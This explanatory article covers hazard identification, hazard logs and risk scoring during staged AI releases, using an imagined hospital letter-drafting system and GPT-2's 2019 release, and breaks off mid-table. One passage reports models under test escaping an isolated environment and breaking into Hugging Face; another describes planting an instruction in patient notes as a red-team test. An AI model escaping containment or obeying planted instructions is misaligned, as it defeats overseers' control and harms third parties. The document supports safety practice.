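# Hazard identification and re-assessment during staged AI deployment

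## Hazards, risks and staged releases

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps. A developer typically tests a new model on isolated computers, lets its employees use it, gives access to a small outside group, and then releases it to everyone. A hospital or government department that adopts the system often does the same on a smaller scale, trying it first on one ward or in one office. Hazard identification is the search for anything that could cause harm during these steps. Re-assessment means searching again, and judging again how serious each hazard is, once people have begun to use the system. Starting with a small group limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do and makes it possible to find the fault before more people use the system.

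The vocabulary of hazards and risks comes from safety engineering, which had formal methods of hazard analysis by the 1940s. Most of the terms are defined in two international documents, ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, and ISO 31073, a glossary of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies both to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and lists where they fit badly.

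### From hazard to harm

A hospital might use a language model to draft the letter sent to a patient's family doctor after a stay. If the model sometimes invents facts, that tendency is a hazard, a potential source of harm. Under ISO 31073, a hazard is a property, condition or state that can cause harm once something activates it. A standard example is high voltage, which is harmless while the cover is on. Similarly, an invented fact does no harm while the draft is unread.

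If a model that drafts a hospital's letters to family doctors writes a dose ten times too high and the letter goes out, that is a hazardous event. If the family doctor prescribes the dose and the patient falls ill, the illness is the harm. The risk is the likelihood of that illness combined with its severity. A control is any measure that prevents the harm, makes it rarer or limits its effects, such as a rule that a hospital doctor must check every draft against the patient's record before signing. AI laboratories usually call a control a safeguard.

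One hazard can lead to many events (the same model might invent an allergy or a follow-up appointment), and one event can have several causes. A team that records only the event, such as "wrong letter sent", still doesn't know whether to change the model, the signing rule or the software between them.

Some sources of risk aren't hazards in this strict sense. If nobody on the ward knows which doctor must sign, that harms no one by itself, but it makes the bad letter more likely. Ziosi and colleagues use the wider ISO term "risk source" to cover such cases. For AI, risk sources include what a model can do, what it tends to do, its affordances (what the deployment lets it do, such as browse, run code or send messages) and the deployment context, meaning the users, tasks, tools and institutions around it. They found that many laboratories' safety frameworks concentrate on the first two and treat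 affordances and context less systematically. This is a problem for staged release because affordances and context may change from one stage to the next even when the model stays the same.

Another school of safety engineering starts from the whole system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a hazard as a system state or condition that could be a source of harm, and ties it to a boundary within which someone has control. In its example, a firm is repairing a roof whose bare edge is a fall hazard, and the firm can fence its own roof but not the neighbour's. On this view, the hospital's hazard is closer to "an unchecked draft can reach the family doctor" than to anything inside the model, because the hospital can change who signs the draft but can't retrain the model.

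Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is the risk that remains with them in place. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 letters a week and five contain an invented fact that could change a patient's treatment. If the checking doctors catch four of the five, one still goes out. The checks cut the likelihood of a wrong dose to a fifth but don't change its severity. This estimate depends on how many errors the doctors catch, and for AI such figures are usually uncertain because many controls are new. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence for their effectiveness severely limited.

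Guide 51 also ranks controls by reliability. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards, then information for the user. The hospital could make the design inherently safer by having ordinary software copy the dose from the prescribing record, so that the model never writes it. The doctor's check is a guard, which can fail. A printed warning that AI drafted the letter is information for the user, and it ranks last because readers may ignore it.

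Laboratories also consider residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, when they decide on a release. Under a procedure that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy. Many developers also argue from marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. A model's marginal risk may be small even as total risk keeps rising, and if every developer uses the latest release as its baseline, no single calculation will show the cumulative increase.

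### Initial and emerging hazards

An initial hazard is one that someone identified before the first release stage began. An emerging hazard appears, or someone first recognises it, after a stage has begun. The invented dose is an initial hazard; any competent team would list it on the first morning. (How teams search, and what they write in the hazard log, the maintained record of each hazard and its controls, are large subjects of their own.)

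Hazards that emerge during a staged release may be new, or they may have been present from the start but undetected. Suppose a hospital is testing a model that drafts letters for doctors to sign. After two months of good drafts, the doctors may start signing without reading, which is a new hazard. Or a new ward may join the trial and discover that the model confuses two drugs with similar names. The model had this flaw from the start, but nobody had requested a letter that would reveal it.

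Either way, the search for hazards has to continue after release. Rismani and colleagues describe a method of hazard analysis whose steps analysts repeat throughout a technology's life, and they list ongoing monitoring and mitigation of new hazards among its benefits. A stricter definition of "emerging" would include only hazards that were absent at design time or that nobody could have analysed then, and would exclude those that a careful team could have found but missed. The date of recognition is easier to use as a test because it doesn't require judging what a team should have known. But the stricter test is useful in a later inquiry, because a missed hazard is a reason to improve the search before release, while a hazard that nobody could have analysed shows the limits of that search.

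In the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for its own departments, the UK government says that initial risk assessments provide a foundation, but that changes in the data, model updates, shifts in how people use the system or outside events later introduce risks that nobody foresaw. It suggests re-assessing after the Alpha and Beta releases, the trial stages of a government digital service.

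Different documents use these terms differently, though. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* defines a risk as a potential future event that affects an organisation's objectives. By that definition the wrong letter is itself a risk, whereas under Guide 51 it would be an event. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad. "Threat modelling" also has more than one meaning. Security engineers use it to mean the study of threats to a system, while Ziosi and colleagues observe that people in frontier AI sometimes use it to mean the threats a system poses to everyone else.

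### The release stages

A release stage is a period in which a defined group may use a system under defined conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research in sandboxes (closed computing environments), internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, or stage gate, to advance. External deployment covers several very different arrangements, so it helps to divide it further.

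| Stage | Users | Tools and reach | Volume of use | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed research | Researchers and automated tests | Isolated machines, ideally without live internet | Set by the developer | Almost everything, if the isolation holds |
| Internal use | Employees | Internet, workplace chat, code and internal systems | Limited by the size of the staff | Access to the model, though not actions already taken |
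| Limited outside access | Chosen partners or testers | Partners' own data and software | Limited by the guest list | Individual accounts or the whole trial |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Whatever outsiders connect to the service | No natural limit | The service, at a cost to everyone who relies on it |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Whatever the holder attaches | Unknown to the developer | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

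The useful controls change as a model moves through the stages in the table. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and relies more on the model's trained behaviour and system-level controls as access widens. Research runs are also the easiest to stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology site's account of the same statement, OpenAI can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. Internal use is harder to contain because employees may connect the model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure.

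Restricting who may use a model at each stage doesn't guarantee that only those users can be harmed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Outsiders also know least about these early stages. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release.

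Limited outside access is the stage that most resembles a pilot. OpenAI began there with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, when it gave the model to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to the Reuters report *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, published by TechCentral. General release increases exposure, the amount of use, which might be counted in conversations, tasks or patients. An event that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not turn up among ten thousand. General release also brings different kinds of users, since the partners a company picks are unlikely to include fraudsters or frightened people asking about chest pain.

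Organizations that adopt a model stage their own rollouts, which rarely line up with the developer's. A hospital may begin its pilot a year after the model's general release. By then the model has had millions of users, but the rollout on that ward is still at its first stage, with a record system, a patient group and a sign-off rule that no earlier user shared.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

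Anyone with suitable hardware and a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can run the model. When a developer keeps the weights and sells access through an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can add a filter overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. As an example, OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency on open weights, described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt the operations of state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo.

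Publishing the weights removes that point of control. Each download is a complete copy that runs without the developer's knowledge, even after the original page is deleted. The developer can release a corrected version, but the old file still works for anyone who doesn't install it. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further, and Ziosi and colleagues cite several studies in which this fine-tuning restored harmful capabilities that the developer had suppressed.

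OpenAI sells API access and acknowledges that its preference for that route is partly commercial. It also acknowledges that open weights let researchers study a model's internals and let organisations run models on their own devices. A developer may reasonably decide that these benefits outweigh the risk. However, a developer that starts with an API can still release the weights later, whereas releasing the weights cannot be undone.

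A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### The origin: GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, is the best-known early staged release of a language model. In 2019, OpenAI published four versions of increasing size, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It made the weights of each version available to everyone at once, so it could not withdraw a version after release and could only decide whether to release the next. Developers in 2026 mostly stage a release by gradually widening the audience for a single model.

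*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's fears that GPT-2 would be used for fake news, impersonation in email, and automated abuse on social media. Between releases, OpenAI watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation for people planning to use the model or sharing code to do so. It also gave four outside research institutions access to the larger versions. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest one, but it set no numerical threshold for either condition.

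Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest. The company took the small last increase as a reason to release the largest model. It was judging marginal risk against the 774-million model, which it had itself released three months earlier and could not withdraw. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and got usable synthetic propaganda, so the hazard was real whether or not anyone had yet exploited it.

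OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. On a website with 10,000 human posts and 100 machine-written ones, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both would flag 95 machine posts and 500 human ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had seen discussion of spam and phishing, but no code or known cases. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this finding was limited, because the monitoring covered public forums, where less skilled actors gather, and state-backed groups are hard to observe. Delaying release was also becoming less useful, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged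 the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

A more lasting criticism is that testers chosen by the developer may worry about losing their access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and proposes that a neutral third party choose who receives early access.

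## Finding hazards before the first release

Teams usually draw up an initial list of hazards in a meeting, where people who know different aspects of the system go through a description of it using a set procedure. The procedure makes them look at parts that nobody was worried about. Safety engineers have many such procedures, and researchers have adapted guideword studies, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI. Each starts from a different point, so each tends to turn up different hazards.

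Consider again the hospital whose language model drafts letters to family doctors. Software collects the notes and the medicines list from the patient's record, the model writes a draft, a hospital doctor checks and signs it, and the software sends it. (The hospital is imaginary, and so are its findings.)

### Guideword studies

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team writes down what each step of a process should do, then pairs a feature of that step with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". Each pair describes a departure from the plan, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which controls already exist. For the medicines in the letter, "no" means the letter has no medicines list, "less" means the list leaves out a drug the patient has just started, and "more" means it includes a drug the patient never took.

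The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is a quicker, related method in which a facilitator goes through the steps asking "what if" questions. A good example is "What if the doctor who signs has never met the patient?" A team pairing "more" and "less" with the contents of a letter would probably not think of that question.

The results of a guideword study depend heavily on which words it uses. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) added some for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works for Britain's workplace safety regulator, but his proposals are not its policy. He tried the words on a driverless factory vehicle. Using "misinterpretation", he identified the hazard that the vehicle could mistake a shiny floor for open space and hit someone, because of glare or a badly calibrated sensor. In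 the hospital, "overconfidence" might lead the team to notice that guessed and recorded diagnoses are worded with equal confidence in the model's output, so the checking doctor can't tell which ones to check. The vehicle worksheets are conceptual, and nobody has compared them with what an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle would find.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts by listing the parts of a system. It then asks how each part could fail and why, traces the effect on the whole system, and notes any control that would catch the failure. In many versions, the team then scores each failure.

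The hospital's software might cut off the newest notes because the model accepts a limited amount of text, and the letter would then leave out a change in medication. The model might state an allergy that nobody recorded. The doctor might overlook either error after a long run of good drafts. Once the team lists these failures, it can see that the hospital relies on one busy doctor to catch almost every error.

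The hospital could add a second model to check the first, but the two might share a weakness. Chambers describes this problem in the factory vehicle, whose built-in fault detector could fail at the same time as the main AI if developers had trained both on similar data. He concludes that a team can't assume its layers of protection are independent.

FMEA is poor at finding hazards that arise when no part fails. Suppose the doctor signs a correct letter at two o'clock, the pharmacist changes a dose at three, and the software sends the letter at five. Everyone did their job and the software worked, but the letter tells the family doctor the wrong dose.

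### System Theoretic Process Analysis

In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations interact, and she and a colleague later built STPA on that idea. Analysts using it describe a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, each of which constrains something else through a "control action". A doctor's signature is a control action because no letter goes out without it. (This is a different use of the word from "control" in the sense of a safeguard.) The analysis has four steps:

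1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The hospital wants to avoid harm to patients and leaks of private information. One hazard is that a letter with a wrong dose reaches the family doctor.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Managers set a deadline for letters, doctors sign or reject drafts, and the software sends whatever a doctor has signed. Arrows down the page stand for control actions and arrows up for feedback, such as the draft that the doctor reads.
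3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways: nobody takes it, somebody takes it wrongly, it comes too early or too late, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. A doctor who signs before the pharmacist has settled the doses has signed too early.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** Analysts call these explanations loss scenarios. The doctor may believe that the software updates the dose after signing, or the managers' deadline may fall before the pharmacist's round. Family doctors may be reporting wrong doses to a complaints office that never tells the ward.

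Each scenario suggests a requirement. The hospital could, for example, block signatures until the pharmacist has closed the medicines list.

STPA misses some hazards too. Analysts who draw the software as one box probably won't notice that it cuts off the newest notes. Whatever the method, somebody has to run this particular model to establish that it mixes up two particular drugs, because discussion alone can't show that.

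| Hazard in the letter system | Guideword study | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter lists a drug the patient never took | Yes, under "more" | Yes, as a failure of the model | Yes, as a wrong signature, with less detail about the model |
| The software cuts off the newest notes | The omission, though perhaps not its cause | Yes, as a failure of the software | Only if the diagram is detailed |
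| The pharmacist changes a dose after the doctor signs | Only if the team tries "early" on the signature | Unlikely, because no part fails | Yes, as a signature that comes too early |
| Reports of errors never reach the ward | Unlikely, unless the team counts reporting as a step | Unlikely, unless the team lists reporting as a part | Yes, as missing feedback |
| The model confuses two particular drugs | Only as a guess | Only as a guess | Only as a guess |

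### STPA on three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three uses of AI: a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies; a Canadian research project in which an algorithm learns how much insulin a diabetic patient needs; and the use of image generators to make storyboards for videos. For each, they analysed three areas separately, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it.

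The sepsis project team made several findings that an audit of the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal. The first was a hazard in the training data. Some measurements might have been recorded only because a doctor already suspected an infection, so a model trained on them could look accurate in tests and still warn no earlier than the doctor. The team also identified 12 unsafe control actions in clinical use, including issuing so many alarms that doctors learn to ignore them. Finally, the control diagram depended on hospital policy. Doctors control the system if they may disregard an alarm, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the system constrains them.

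The insulin analysis was narrower. Its hazards during operation were doses that were too large or too small, and its 17 unsafe control actions were all functional failures, such as a late delivery or a bad glucose reading. In the storyboard analysis, many problems came from how teams worked together. For example, one of the 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data was that the team responsible for ethical and safety requirements might deliver them too late. This could happen if the team was overloaded, and the product team would then go ahead with old filters.

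Rismani and colleagues also extended STPA by treating changing capabilities as a class of loss scenario. Ordinary STPA deals with systems whose abilities stay fixed, but retraining, updates or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than its owners change the safeguards.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. Describing every relationship as control and feedback makes collaboration and social influence hard to represent. Analysts decide what to include, and careless ones can omit social factors entirely. The method also takes time and expertise. In the storyboard case, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three areas. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts examine the same system and compare their lists. In their own study, one person led all three analyses, then checked the results with experts and against the literature.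 Both medical systems were still in research, so nobody could compare the hazards identified with what went wrong in routine use.

### Starting from a ready-made list

A team can also start with hazards that other people have already found. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) collects 24 from the literature and builds a procedure around them. It defines an "AI hazard" as a root cause that stops a system from doing its intended job. For example, if a car's cameras detect darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably, the AI hazard might be unbalanced training data.

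The procedure has three steps, which the team repeats at every stage of the system's life:

- **Identification.** The team selects the hazards that can arise at the current stage. Domain experts and data scientists then strike out those that don't apply to the project and write down why.
- **Assessment.** For a technical hazard, the team chooses a measurement and an acceptable limit. For a procedural one, such as a poor choice of model, a second person reviews the developer's written reasons.
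- **Treatment.** The team reduces any hazard that exceeds its limit and then measures again, because one fix can cause another problem. Making a model less sensitive to noise, for instance, can lower its overall accuracy.

The team repeats the process until every hazard is within its limit. If it concludes that this is impossible, it stops and tells the developer, who has to add other safeguards.

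Many of the hazards apply at more than one stage:

| Life-cycle stage | Hazards that apply | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 7 | Too much automation; a poor description of where the system will operate |
| Data collection and preparation | 11 | Wrong labels; data that an attacker has tampered with |
| Modelling | 9 | Learning the training examples too closely; unreliable behaviour in rare cases |
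| Evaluation and deployment | 6 | Real inputs that differ from the test data |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 7 | Inputs that change gradually over time |

Only three of the 24 hazards on Schnitzer and colleagues' list belong solely to the last two stages, so the list is more useful for building a system than for widening its release. They developed it around one industrial project and expected to extend it. The list does not include language models inventing facts.

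The project was a neural network for detecting a kind of electrical fault that can start wildfires. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the procedure in four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert, and reported on four of the hazards. They ruled out discrimination because the network used only voltage and current readings. They set aside deliberate attacks on the inputs, which they judged extremely unlikely, but kept ordinary measurement noise as a concern. To deal with changing inputs, they proposed comparing new readings with the training data at regular intervals.

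They claim that the case shows the framework is effective, but they did not measure any improvement in a finished system. The written reasons for excluding hazards still look valuable for a staged release. If the operator later connected the network to sensors that outsiders could reach, someone could look up why the team had ignored attacks and see that the reason no longer held.

### Taxonomies, capability tests and red teams

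Much larger catalogues, such as the AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas, cover many kinds of risk, and MITRE ATLAS lists tactics for attacking AI systems. A hospital team that has focused on wrong doses might consult one and notice that it overlooked privacy. However, Ziosi and colleagues report a warning from Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. Databases of past incidents have a similar weakness, since many rely on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity.

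A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The hospital could give its model 500 old records and count the wrong medicines in the drafts. This would probably reveal that the model confuses the two drugs, if enough records mentioned them. Frontier laboratories run much harder tests, such as checking whether a model can help someone attack a computer network. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these tests can understate a model's abilities if the testers allow less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the result.

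In open-ended red teaming, people try to make a system misbehave without working from a fixed set of tests. A tester might hide an instruction in a hospital patient's notes and see whether the model follows it. The hazard is real if the model follows the instruction, but the hospital learns less if it doesn't, because a more persistent or inventive attacker might still succeed.

### The focus on capabilities

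Critics say that frontier laboratories rely too heavily on capability tests. Ziosi and colleagues found that the laboratories' safety frameworks treat affordances and context less systematically than capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. Laboratories typically set a capability threshold and add safeguards when a model crosses it. The threshold substitutes for a direct estimate of risk, and it works badly for hazards that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of people's rights. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds that the laboratories don't describe any structured hazard analysis in detail, and suggests STPA as a check on what their thresholds cover.

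There is a good case for the laboratories' approach, though. Severe misuse usually depends on capability. If a model can't help design a dangerous pathogen, it can't give that help to anyone in any setting, so one reliable test result can rule out many scenarios at once. A laboratory can run the test before release, when it has no outside users to observe. It also shouldn't wait to learn about this kind of hazard from experience, because a single successful misuse could kill a great many people.

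This argument works only if the test brings out everything the model could do with the tools people later attach to it. A laboratory therefore has to think about affordances even to measure capability properly. The argument also applies only to harms that need a capable model. A mediocre model can cause a wrong dose to be sent out if the doctor is in a hurry. Capability tests are a sensible first priority for a laboratory worried about weapons, but a hospital would learn little from them about its own letters, and it knows far more than the laboratory about who signs them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues for a hazard analysis that covers capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances together.

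### Why the list is never complete

Using several methods finds more hazards but will still miss some. Some of the evidence comes from ordinary healthcare. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service that manages patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff spent two hours on SWIFT, and five others spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the FMEA group found 72, but fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group marked for further analysis and rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list.

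Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next. Potts and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate the total number of risks in the service. The FMEA group had found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, counting partial matches as half. If it had also found 37% of all the risks, its list of 72 would imply a total of about 195. The formula Potts and colleagues used, which corrects for small samples, gave 190. The two lists together contained roughly 110 different risks, so by this estimate about 80 were missed by both groups.

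That figure is rough because it assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. Both groups will tend to notice the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The study also can't establish which method is better, since the groups had different members and amounts of time. In an earlier test that Potts and colleagues cite, two groups used FMEA on the same process and still had only a few risks in common. A hospital that holds one meeting with one group will probably get only a partial list, whichever method it picks.

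Some of the omissions in the warfarin study arose because both groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only what the service itself controlled. Both largely missed poor communication with other services, although investigations of past incidents had identified it as a key problem. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this off the final list because it didn't fit the procedure. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the service took blood.

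The boundary of the analysis is harder to draw for AI because people find new uses for a general-purpose model, and many harms appear only after someone builds it into another product. In a staged release, the team may also draw its diagram before anyone has chosen the users or tools for the later stages. Potts and colleagues recommend that teams record the issues they consider out of scope and review them regularly. For instance, the hospital might decide that what family doctors do with the letters is out of scope, but it could still write the question down and name someone to return to it before the next ward joins the trial.

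## Recording and scoring hazards in a log

A team needs to record the hazards it finds in enough detail that someone else can check the reasoning months later, when the system has more users. Safety engineers keep this record in a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes it as a continually updated record of hazards, the accidents they could cause and the sequences of events that link the two. The log covers accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have. The guidance is for military projects, not AI, but military equipment also changes during its life, and the people who accepted a risk may have left by the time anyone asks why.

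### What an entry contains

Suppose the hospital's letter assistant sometimes leaves out a patient's allergy. The invented entry below contains what a team would need to review the hazard before a wider release.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and version | H-07, version 3 |
| Cause | Some allergies are in free-text notes, where the model can overlook them |
| Event | A signed letter reaches the family doctor without an allergy that the hospital had recorded |
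| Harm | The family doctor prescribes the drug and the patient has an allergic reaction |
| Assumptions | The assistant and the checking doctor together miss an allergy in 1 letter in 20,000; the family doctor has no other record of it |
| Release stage | One ward, 500 letters |
| Controls | In place: a doctor checks each draft. Planned: software compares the letter with the recorded allergies |
| Evidence | Tests on old records, with the date and model version; the judgement of two doctors |
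| Score | Likelihood 1, impact 4, total 4 |
| Owners | The clinical director for the remaining risk; the software manager for the planned comparison |
| Status | Open |
| Initial or emerging | Initial |

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends recording hazards and accidents separately and linking them. A patient might also have an allergic reaction because the hospital sent a correct letter to the wrong practice. Someone investigating the reaction should be able to find both entries.

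Ziosi and colleagues advise teams to record the scope and assumptions behind each risk they identify, the method they used and every later change. The allergy entry relies heavily on an assumption about the family doctor's own records. If most family doctors already know about their patients' allergies, few omissions will hurt anyone. If the hospital starts writing to practices that have only just taken on a patient, the same omission becomes more dangerous, although the model hasn't changed.

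The entry also separates existing controls from proposed ones, as the ministry's guidance requires. Otherwise, a hazard can look well controlled because of software that has not been written.

The log should also make clear what each control does. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* sorts risk responses into avoidance, limitation, transference and acceptance. It classes the rule that users should check AI-generated content for accuracy as transference, which it defines as shifting liability and responsibility to a third party. Shifting responsibility to a doctor doesn't by itself make missing allergies rarer, which is why Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their definition of mitigation. The hospital should therefore record both that its doctors are responsible for catching omissions and how many they catch.

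Sources differ on who should own a hazard. Because most hazards have several controls of different types, the UK Ministry of Defence assigns an owner to each control and leaves the hazard itself with whoever has authority over the whole project. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. A log entry can name both a control owner and a risk owner. In the hospital, the software manager has to deliver the planned comparison, and the clinical director has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

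*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) provides a template for scoring a hazard before and after the recommended controls. Teams recalculate the score each time they add controls. Keeping both scores makes it easier to see how much the hospital relies on a control, and so how much it would lose if the control failed.

The last field lets the team count the emerging hazards at the end of a stage and look for a pattern. If most of them came from the software around the model, for example, the team probably paid too little attention to that software in its original search.

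### Keeping the log up to date

The UK Ministry of Defence expects a project to start its log as early as possible and keep it for the whole life of the equipment. An administrator can add, edit and close entries, while other project staff can only read them. The administrator updates the log when someone identifies a hazard, a relevant incident occurs or new information arrives about an existing entry. Regular reviews catch changes that nobody reported. A journal records when each entry was made and which analyses and meetings it came from.

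Every entry stays in the log. If a hazard no longer applies, the administrator closes its entry, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and writes down the justification. For example, if the hospital closed an entry on mistranslation because the trial ward only writes letters in English, it could reopen the entry when a ward with many overseas patients asked to join.

An entry stays open until someone confirms that every agreed control is complete. For example, the ministry notes that a control may depend on an operating procedure that staff don't write until long after the team identified the hazard. It also says that equipment shouldn't go into use, or into any trial where it could be dangerous, until someone has formally declared that its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing them further would cost grossly more than the improvement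 was worth. The ministry allows exceptions only in rare cases and under strict rules. By this standard, the hospital would still need the controls required for a pilot even if it called the first ward one.

Some hazards are another organisation's responsibility. If the model confuses two drugs, the hospital can add a check, but only the developer can retrain the model. A military project passes information about such hazards to the person responsible and records that it has done so. The hospital should also record the developer's reply, so that nobody assumes a hazard has been fixed because it was reported.

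The ministry warns that vague entries are hard to correct later, because the log has to keep a clear record of changes. An entry called "hallucination" might cover invented doses, allergies and appointments, which have different causes and need different controls. After a year of use, someone would have to work out which evidence belonged to which hazard.

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for recording risks, but lets departments use an existing risk register if staff can see and update the risks, controls and owners in it. Using an existing register saves effort, but one designed for budgets and deadlines may lack fields for the model version or release stage. The Government Digital Service also encourages departments to keep a central log and share it, so that central government can see where work on causes and treatments would help most.

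### Hazard logs and system cards

Frontier laboratories publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues think that these cards, along with published evaluations, leave the laboratories well placed to keep hazard logs. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work at the software company Red Hat, are more critical. In *Blueprints of Trust*, they found that few cards recorded failures in use or later fixes. Most cards were PDFs or web pages that software couldn't easily compare. Most also concentrated on the model and left out the software around it, such as caches and access controls. If a chatbot leaked private information because a cache had stored it for too long, a card about the model wouldn't help anyone trace the fault.

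The comparison is slightly unfair, because a system card is a public document and a hazard log usually isn't. A system card is closer to what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a Hazard Log Report, a snapshot of the log on a given date. But the ministry also requires a maintained log behind the snapshot, which auditors and regulators can inspect. Readers of a system card usually can't tell whether such a log exists, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta was the only company it assessed whose framework committed to looking for new risks after deployment or feeding discovered risks back into its risk models.

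Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a Hazard-Aware System Card that would contain a description of the whole system, a log of hazards with a probability and safeguards for each, and a list of incidents and fixes. Each hazard would have an identifier such as ASH-2025-0142 (ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard), similar to those security engineers give software flaws.

In their invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the hazard a number, engineers tighten a filter and the chatbot's instructions, and the next version of the card records the two changes and includes a link to the incident report. Because software could read the card, a company could automatically block any release with a hazard that has no recorded control status.

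The example also contains an entry that a reviewer should question. In an earlier update, engineers adjusted the model's parameters to make it faster, and the card lists no effect on safety components. Such a change can alter the model's answers, so an entry like this needs a test result to support it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish the design, the testing methods and the general hazards, but share the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard only with trusted people. They acknowledge that identifiers might overlap if every developer assigned its own. Their software for generating the cards automatically is a proof of concept, and they don't report results from a product in use.

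### The UK government's scoring method

A log may contain hundreds of entries, so teams score them to decide which to deal with first. Under the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a team gives each risk a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, which produces a total between 1 and 25. The toolkit has several measures of impact, and financial loss is the easiest to compare:

| Score | Likelihood | Probability | Impact | Financial loss |
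|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Under 5% | Negligible | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5–20% | Minor | £10,000–£50,000 |
| 3 | Possible | 20–50% | Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | Likely | 50–80% | Major | £200,000–£1 million |
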